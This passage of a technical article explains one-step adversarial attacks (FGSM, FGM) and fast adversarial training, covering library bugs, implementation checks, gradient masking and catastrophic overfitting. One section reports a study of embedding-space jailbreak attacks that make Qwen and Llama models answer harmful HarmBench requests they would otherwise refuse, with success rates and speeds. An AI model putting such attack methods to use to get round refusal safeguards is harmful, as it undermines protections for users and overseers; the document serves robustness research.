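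ART's optional search increases the step size by a fixed amount until the label changes or the step reaches ε. With the default increment of 0.1 and maximum of 0.3, it tries only step sizes of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. For the earlier two-input classifier, whose label changes just above 0.25 under FGSM, the search would stop at 0.3.

Foolbox's *Gradient-based attacks* describes how FGSM in older versions of the library gradually enlarges the step until the model misclassifies the input. The average perturbation size from this implementation is therefore informative, unlike the average from a fixed-budget one.

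CleverHans is also less actively maintained. The software index Ecosyste.ms recorded almost two years without a change to its code.

### The error in ART's l1 rule

For an l1 budget, ART divided the gradient by its l1 norm, which spreads the budget over every value instead of putting it all on the value with the largest absolute gradient. A user reported this error on GitHub in *L¹ FGM is wrong + extend to all p >= 1*.

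Both steps have an l1 norm of 1 before multiplication by ε, so checking the size of the output would not have revealed the error. But for g = (5, −3, 1, −1), the old rule gains 3.6 per unit of budget, while the correct rule gains 5. For a 224 by 224 colour photograph with a roughly Gaussian gradient, the old rule would achieve about 27% of the best possible gain.

Élie Goudout corrected the rule in the GitHub pull request *FGM and PGD* and extended it to every p ≥ 1, using a formula equivalent to Lyu and colleagues'. Trusted-AI's *ART 1.18.0* release notes list the change, although ART's documentation for the one-step attack still mentions only three norms. Goudout left exact projection for general p as future work. The default method brings a perturbation within its budget but may not move it to the nearest allowed point.

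Published l1 results computed with earlier versions of ART may therefore overstate the robustness of models. The error did not affect FGSM or the l2 rule.

### The cost of a step

FGSM and FGM each need one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute g. Taking signs or dividing by a norm adds almost no computation. For most networks, computing the input gradient takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Software that also computes the weight derivatives, which the attack doesn't use, roughly doubles the arithmetic in the backward pass. Testing whether the attack worked takes another forward pass.

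In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) measured the speed of attacks that perturb the embeddings of a language model's prompt. On Qwen3-4B, FGSM and FGM each produced 5.1 perturbations per second, while ten-step PGD produced 0.5.

They then removed the backward pass from the attack. Their method runs the network only as far as an intermediate layer and predicts the gradient from that layer's output with a linear formula. They fit the formula beforehand by ridge regression on examples whose true gradients they had computed. The attack then takes its usual step with the predicted gradient.

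In their tests, an attack succeeds if the model answers a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. The table shows results on prompts from HarmBench, a standard test set of such requests.

| Model and attack | Success, true gradient | Success, predicted gradient | Successes per second, true gradient | Successes per second, predicted gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, FGSM | 12.6% | 6.8% | 0.65 | 4.11 |
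| Qwen3-4B, FGM | 9.7% | 4.2% | 0.50 | 2.51 |
| Llama-2-7B, FGSM | 18.6% | 15.4% | 1.37 | 7.28 |
| Llama-2-7B, FGM | 10.0% | 2.1% | 0.74 | 1.01 |

The paper's main figure, a 532% increase in throughput, comes from the first row, where the predicted gradient fooled the model about half as often per attempt but allowed about twelve times as many attempts per second. For FGM on Llama 2, successes per second increased by only 36%, which is well within the margin of error.

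Results also varied between test sets. On JailbreakBench, another set of harmful requests, replacing the true gradient with the predicted one on Qwen2.5-3B cut FGSM's success rate from 22% to 4% but raised FGM's from 8% to 22%. Taking more steps did not make up for the prediction errors. On Qwen3-4B, ten-step PGD succeeded on 35.6% of HarmBench prompts with true gradients and 3.9% with predicted ones.

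These speeds exclude the time needed to fit the formula, which was 159 to 260 seconds for FGM on Qwen2.5-3B. Prediction saved time overall only after 1,280 to 2,113 attempts. The HarmBench test split has 320 prompts, so a single pass through it would be faster with true gradients. The formula must also be refitted for each new model or attack objective, and possibly for a new kind of prompt, so it is most useful for attacking one fixed model many times. In adversarial training the weights keep changing, so the formula would soon be out of date.

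### Checking an implementation

A low success rate can mean that the model is robust or that the attack code is weak, as the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* points out. A few quick checks help distinguish between the two.

Measuring the perturbations reveals scaling errors. Before clipping, every FGM step should have an l2 norm of ε, and every FGSM step should change each value by ε unless its gradient is zero. The scio function checks that each example's direction has a norm within 0.001 of 1. After clipping, no perturbation should exceed its budget. Anyone running the attack should also count the unchanged images, because a large number suggests zero gradients, in which case the attack's failure is not evidence of robustness.

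Attacking the same image alone and in a batch should give the same perturbation, apart from rounding. If it doesn't, the code may be computing one norm for the whole batch, or the model may still be in training mode, where dropout is random and batch normalisation makes each image's output depend on the others.

At small ε, the loss should rise by about ε‖g‖1 for FGSM and ε‖g‖2 for FGM, as the linear approximation predicts. In the two-input example, an FGSM step with ε = 0.1 raises the loss by 15% more than predicted, and a step with ε = 0.01 raises it by 1.5% more. The mismatch should keep shrinking until ε is so small that rounding errors dominate. If the loss falls, the step probably has the wrong sign. For a targeted attack, the loss for the chosen label should fall.

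These checks could all have missed ART's l1 error, because the old step had the right norm and raised the loss. Comparing the increase in loss with the budget times the dual norm of g would have caught it. A simpler test is to compare directions at the same small budget, before clipping. At equal l2 norm, FGM should raise the loss at least as much as FGSM, and at equal l-infinity norm, FGSM should raise it at least as much as FGM.

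## Training models on one-step examples

Adversarial training reruns the attack for every batch, so training with a ten-step attack takes roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training. Training with FGSM takes roughly twice as much.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained on clean and FGSM examples together, using the loss

αJ(x, y) + (1 − α)J(x + ε sign(g), y)

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" set α to 0.5, which weights the losses on clean and FGSM examples equally, and tried no other value. On MNIST, this lowered a maxout network's error on clean digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. Error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, apparently for a larger network with 1,600 units per layer instead of 240. When the trained network misclassified an FGSM example, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

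FGSM examples computed on the original network caused 19.6% error on the adversarially trained one, slightly more than the 17.9% caused by examples computed on the adversarially trained network. An attacker with full access to a network should do at least as well as one without it. The difference is small, but it may have been an early sign that the adversarially trained network's gradients had become poorly suited to computing attacks.

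### Robust to one step but not to several

Kurakin and colleagues applied the idea to an Inception v3 network on ImageNet. In each batch of 32 images, they replaced 16 with adversarial versions and weighted each of these 0.3 times as much as a clean image, so adversarial examples made up 23% of the total weight. The attack was a single sign step towards the class that the network considered least likely. They drew a random ε of up to 16 grey levels for each image, because networks trained at one fixed ε became robust only to that ε.

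The table shows accuracy at ε = 16. The two iterative rows come from slightly earlier in training.

| Attack | Ordinary network | Network trained on one-step examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterative, towards the least likely class | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| Basic iterative method | 25.9% | 23.2% |

Training almost closed the gap between accuracy on clean and one-step examples but gave practically no protection against iterative ones. The one-step results alone give reason to doubt the trained network's robustness. Its accuracy was 73.5% at ε = 2 and 73.9% at ε = 16, although the larger budget allows every perturbation that the smaller one does. An effective attack would have lowered accuracy more at ε = 16 than at ε = 2.

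Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative examples, but this took a lot of computation and didn't make the network robust. They suggested that much larger models might be needed. Mądry and colleagues later made iterative training work on smaller images, and it became the standard that researchers try to match with one-step methods.

### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues trained a network on FGSM examples, it classified FGSM examples at ε = 8 more accurately (88.7%) than clean images (76.6%). They called this effect label leaking.

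FGSM computes its gradient from the correct label, so the pattern of signs carries information about that label. Logistic regression is the extreme case. Every image labelled 1 gets the same perturbation and every image labelled −1 gets its exact opposite, so the perturbation alone identifies the label. A deep network's perturbations vary more, but after training on enough of them, the network can learn to use similar clues.

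The remedy is to compute the attack without the correct label. Kurakin and colleagues recommend using the network's predicted label when testing robustness, but using it in training barely helped. After 90,000 steps, a network trained on FGSM with predicted labels had 42.0% accuracy against ordinary FGSM at ε = 4, compared with 39.0% for a network without adversarial training. Training on steps towards the least likely class gave 75.1%, and steps towards a randomly chosen class worked equally well.

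The effect also disappeared when they used an iterative attack, presumably because its perturbations are less predictable. They found that the MNIST network from 2014 had leaked labels too, but at most 79 out of 10,000. The attack caused far more errors than that, which explains why nobody had noticed the leaking.

### Gradient masking

The usual explanation for why the network trained on least-likely-class steps failed against iterative attacks is gradient masking, in which an attacker can no longer use a network's gradients to find damaging perturbations, although such perturbations still exist near the input. Label leaking can't explain the failure, since that training never used the correct label to compute a perturbation.

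Training on FGSM examples lowers the loss at x + ε sign(g). It can do this by flattening the loss all around x, which makes the network more robust, or by making the loss low where the step lands and high elsewhere.

Suppose the loss at distance t along the FGSM direction is 0.1 + 40t − 400t², and ε is 0.1. The slope at the original image is 40, so the linearised loss gives a rise of 4. But the actual loss at t = 0.1 is 0.1, the same as at the start, and the correct class has a probability of 0.90. At half the step, t = 0.05, the loss is 1.1 and the probability is 0.33. A two-class network would therefore misclassify the image at half the step, but would look robust if tested only with FGSM at the full budget.

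In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) proposed a simple way to get past this kind of masking. The attacker first takes a small random step of size α in every pixel, then computes the gradient at the new point and takes a sign step of size ε − α. No pixel changes by more than ε, and the attack still needs only one gradient, but it avoids the gradient at x, where training has distorted the loss the most.

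"Ensemble Adversarial Training: Attacks and Defenses" computed some of its adversarial training examples on other networks with fixed weights, so the network being trained can't weaken those examples by distorting its own gradients.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Interest in one-step training revived when *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) showed that FGSM with a random start could train networks that resist iterative attacks. The paper also described how such training fails, a problem called catastrophic overfitting. For many epochs (passes through the training data), the network resists FGSM and PGD about equally well. Then, often within a single epoch, its accuracy under PGD drops to almost zero while its accuracy under FGSM stays high or rises.

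Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 8/255 and saved the weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86%, so testing with a weak iterative attack can fail to reveal the collapse.

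More frequent measurements showed a short warning period of 200 to 300 batches before the collapse, during which the cosine between the training attack's direction and PGD's direction fell from 0.79 to 0.32.

Pan also compared the collapsed weights with a running average of the weights, which was still robust. Moving in a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by no more than 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness. Minimizing the training loss therefore does almost nothing to undo the change, which explains why networks rarely recover but not why the drift begins when it does.

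*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, shortly before the collapse, a few FGSM training examples have a lower loss than the clean images they came from. With slightly more curvature, the FGSM step in the quadratic example would also lower the loss.

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, tested a collapsed network, trained at 8/255, with FGSM at many step sizes. Its accuracy was high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255, as if it had learned to handle only steps close to the training size. They call this epsilon overfitting. Kurakin and colleagues' observation about training at a fixed ε was an early version of the same finding.

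*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares catastrophic overfitting to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a model give a particular output. In this view, the network overfits to the perturbation, which acts as a trigger. This is similar to label leaking.

### Random starts and gradient alignment

Wong and colleagues' method, usually called FGSM-RS, adds uniform noise between −ε and ε to every pixel, takes a sign step from the noisy image, and clips the total change to the budget. It delays the collapse but does not reliably prevent it at larger budgets.

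Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, argued that the noise helps mainly by making the perturbations smaller and that its randomness matters little. If the step has size ε and the noise doesn't affect its sign, half the pixels change by the full ε and the changes to the rest are spread evenly between 0 and ε. The root mean square change is 0.82ε, compared with ε for plain FGSM.

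"Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training" proposes GradAlign, which directly discourages the loss from bending by adding a penalty equal to 1 minus the cosine similarity between the gradient at the image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. Lowering this penalty requires derivatives of gradients, so training takes nearly three times as long as with plain FGSM.

*Make Some Noise*, by de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), introduces N-FGSM, which uses stronger noise than FGSM-RS, typically up to 2ε per pixel, and leaves out the clipping. A pixel can then change by up to 3ε, and the root mean square change is about 1.53ε. N-FGSM is nevertheless more stable than FGSM-RS, so smaller perturbations can't be the only reason that noise helps.

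Mehouachi and Jabari compared these methods on CIFAR-10 with a wide ResNet. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack, with the same l-infinity budget in training and testing. The last column gives the results for their own method.

| Budget | FGSM | FGSM-RS | N-FGSM | Adaptive norm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2/255 | 74.7% | 71.5% | 73.1% | 76.1% |
| 4/255 | 61.6% | 54.9% | 59.8% | 62.1% |
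| 8/255 | 0.0% | 35.8% | 41.7% | 42.4% |
| 12/255 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 30.2% | 32.1% |
| 16/255 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 22.5% | 25.9% |

At the two smallest budgets, plain FGSM did better than both noisy versions, so noise is useful only where FGSM would otherwise collapse. This comparison doesn't include GradAlign, but its accuracy under 50-step PGD was within about a percentage point of N-FGSM's at both 8/255 and 16/255.

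The FGSM-RS figure at 8/255 is doubtful. Another table in Mehouachi and Jabari's paper lists 0% accuracy for FGSM-RS at this budget under PGD, a weaker test than AutoAttack. The two figures must come from different training runs, one of which collapsed.

Teymourian and colleagues instead vary the step size. They compute v, the slope of the loss along the sign direction after the step divided by the slope before it. If the slope changes at a steady rate, the loss peaks at the step size divided by 1 − v. In the quadratic example, the slope goes from 40 to −40, so v is −1 and the peak is at half the step, as before. SORA uses a version of this formula to set the maximum step for the next batch, then draws each pixel's step at random between zero and that maximum.

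One-step training already computes both gradients, so SORA needs no extra passes. The cosine between them also gives early warning that FGSM and PGD accuracies will separate. In one run, it began to fall about 50 batches before the gap became visible.

### Does the choice of norm matter?

Mehouachi and Jabari started from the observation that training collapsed under an l-infinity budget of 8/255 but not under an l2 budget of 32/255. But the l2 budget that matches 8/255 on CIFAR-10 is 1.74, about 14 times as large as 32/255. The l2 training changed pixels by a root mean square of only 0.58 grey levels, compared with 8 for FGSM. Plain FGSM is also stable when its budget is small enough.

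They then trained models with a fixed lp norm between l2 and l-infinity, using the general formula derived earlier and keeping ε at 8/255. Models trained with low values of p never collapsed but reached only 20% to 40% accuracy under PGD. Those trained with p of 32 or above were more robust at first and then collapsed. On CIFAR-100, the collapse began at p = 16.

Perturbation size is again part of the explanation. At a fixed ε, the largest possible l2 norm of the perturbation shrinks along with p:

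| p | Largest l2 norm, relative to FGSM |
| --- | --- |
| 2 (FGM) | 1.8% |
| 4 | 13% |
| 16 | 60% |
| 32 | 78% |
| ∞ (FGSM) | 100% |

These experiments don't include a fair test of the norm, which would be to train a model with FGM at an l2 budget of 1.74 and see whether it collapses.

Their explanation of the collapse depends on how concentrated the gradient is. They measure this with a participation ratio, which is d times the squared cosine between the FGM and FGSM steps. The ratio is roughly the number of input values that contribute to the gradient. For the gradient (5, −3, 1, −1), the cosine is 0.83 and the ratio is 2.8 out of 4.

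Mehouachi and Jabari propose that when the gradient is concentrated, the wide angle between the two steps lets the network resist FGSM without resisting stronger attacks. In their runs, the participation ratio dropped sharply as the collapse began. That timing fits the hypothesis, but the collapse could also have caused the concentration.

Their method chooses p separately for every image, to keep the cosine between the training step and the gradient above a threshold τ. If c is the cosine for FGSM, the rule is approximately

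p\* = 1 + (τ/c − 1)/ΔH

Here p\* is the dual exponent from the earlier derivation. The entropy gap, ΔH, measures how unequal the gradient's entries are. Each entry's share is its absolute value divided by the sum of all the absolute values. ΔH is the plain average of the shares' negative logarithms minus their average weighted by the shares. For (5, −3, 1, −1), ΔH is 0.46. Raising the cosine from 0.83 to about 0.9 requires a p\* of 1.17, or p = 6.7. The first input value then moves 1.33 times as far as the last, compared with 5 times under FGM.

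This method's measured advantage over N-FGSM depends on the test. At 16/255, it beat N-FGSM by 12 percentage points under 50-step PGD but by only 3.4 under AutoAttack. On ImageNet at 6/255, where plain FGSM collapsed to 0.08% accuracy, the method kept 19.8% under PGD and N-FGSM kept 17.1%.

Mehouachi and Jabari ran a control experiment to separate the effect of the norm from that of two additions to their method. The additions were a noisy start and a penalty on the difference between the network's outputs before and after the attack step. With them, the method reached 49.6% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. With the same additions and an ordinary FGSM step, two of three runs reached 49.3%, and the third collapsed. The intermediate norm therefore seems to help mainly with stability, but it doesn't always prevent collapse. On CIFAR-100, their method without the additions collapsed late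 in training.

### One-step against iterative training

Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared about twenty fast methods using the same networks, training schedule and data. They kept the weights from each run that did best against ten-step PGD on held-out images, so a run that collapsed late in training can still score fairly well.

The next table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, with training times on CIFAR-10 relative to plain FGSM. The last two rows come from separate papers, one by Mehouachi and Jabari and one by Pan, that used the same protocol. LIET is a 2025 method that removes label information during training.

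| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD | 44.3% | 21.4% | 17.0% | 3.5 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% | 3.5 |
| FGSM | 37.3% | 16.6% | 14.9% | 1.0 |
| FGSM-RS | 43.1% | 21.4% | 16.3% | 0.95 |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 25.4% | 17.9% | 2.8 |
| N-FGSM | 47.8% | 24.9% | 18.8% | 0.97 |
| LIET | 50.0% | 26.6% | 19.9% | 1.3 |
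| Adaptive norm, noisy start and output penalty | 49.6% | 26.4% | not given | 1.4 |
| Output penalties with weight resets | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% | about 1.9 |

Weight averaging means testing a running average of the weights instead of the latest weights. The fast methods also use it, so the second row is the fair comparison. Most of one-step training's lead of several points over the first row comes from the averaging. Against the second row, the best one-step methods roughly match iterative training and take about a third to a half as long.

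Pan's method, in the last row, penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. It also resets the weights to their running average if accuracy under PGD on held-out images falls more than eight points below its best value. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the resets, and none did with them.

There is little evidence that the resets themselves help. They occurred in only one of the four CIFAR-10 runs and never on the other two datasets, so the benefit there came from the output penalties. Pan acknowledges that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%. The resets also can't rescue plain FGSM training, because the running average eventually loses its robustness too.

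### Training language models in embedding space

Recent work on language models tends to use l2 budgets, as Miyato and colleagues did for text classifiers, but with many steps. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) trains GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) on a weighted mixture of clean and adversarial losses like the one from 2014. The attack starts from random noise and takes ten steps. Each step moves every token's embedding along its own normalised gradient, then projects the perturbation back into an l2 ball. This repeats the FGM step, with a separate budget for each token instead of one for the whole text.

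The ball's radius is 5% to 10% of the average embedding length, so the model can't weaken the attack by enlarging its embeddings. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) also bounds each embedding's perturbation in l2 in its theoretical analysis. The GPT-2 experiments varied the radius and the weight of the adversarial loss but not the norm, so they don't show whether sign steps would train a language model better or worse.
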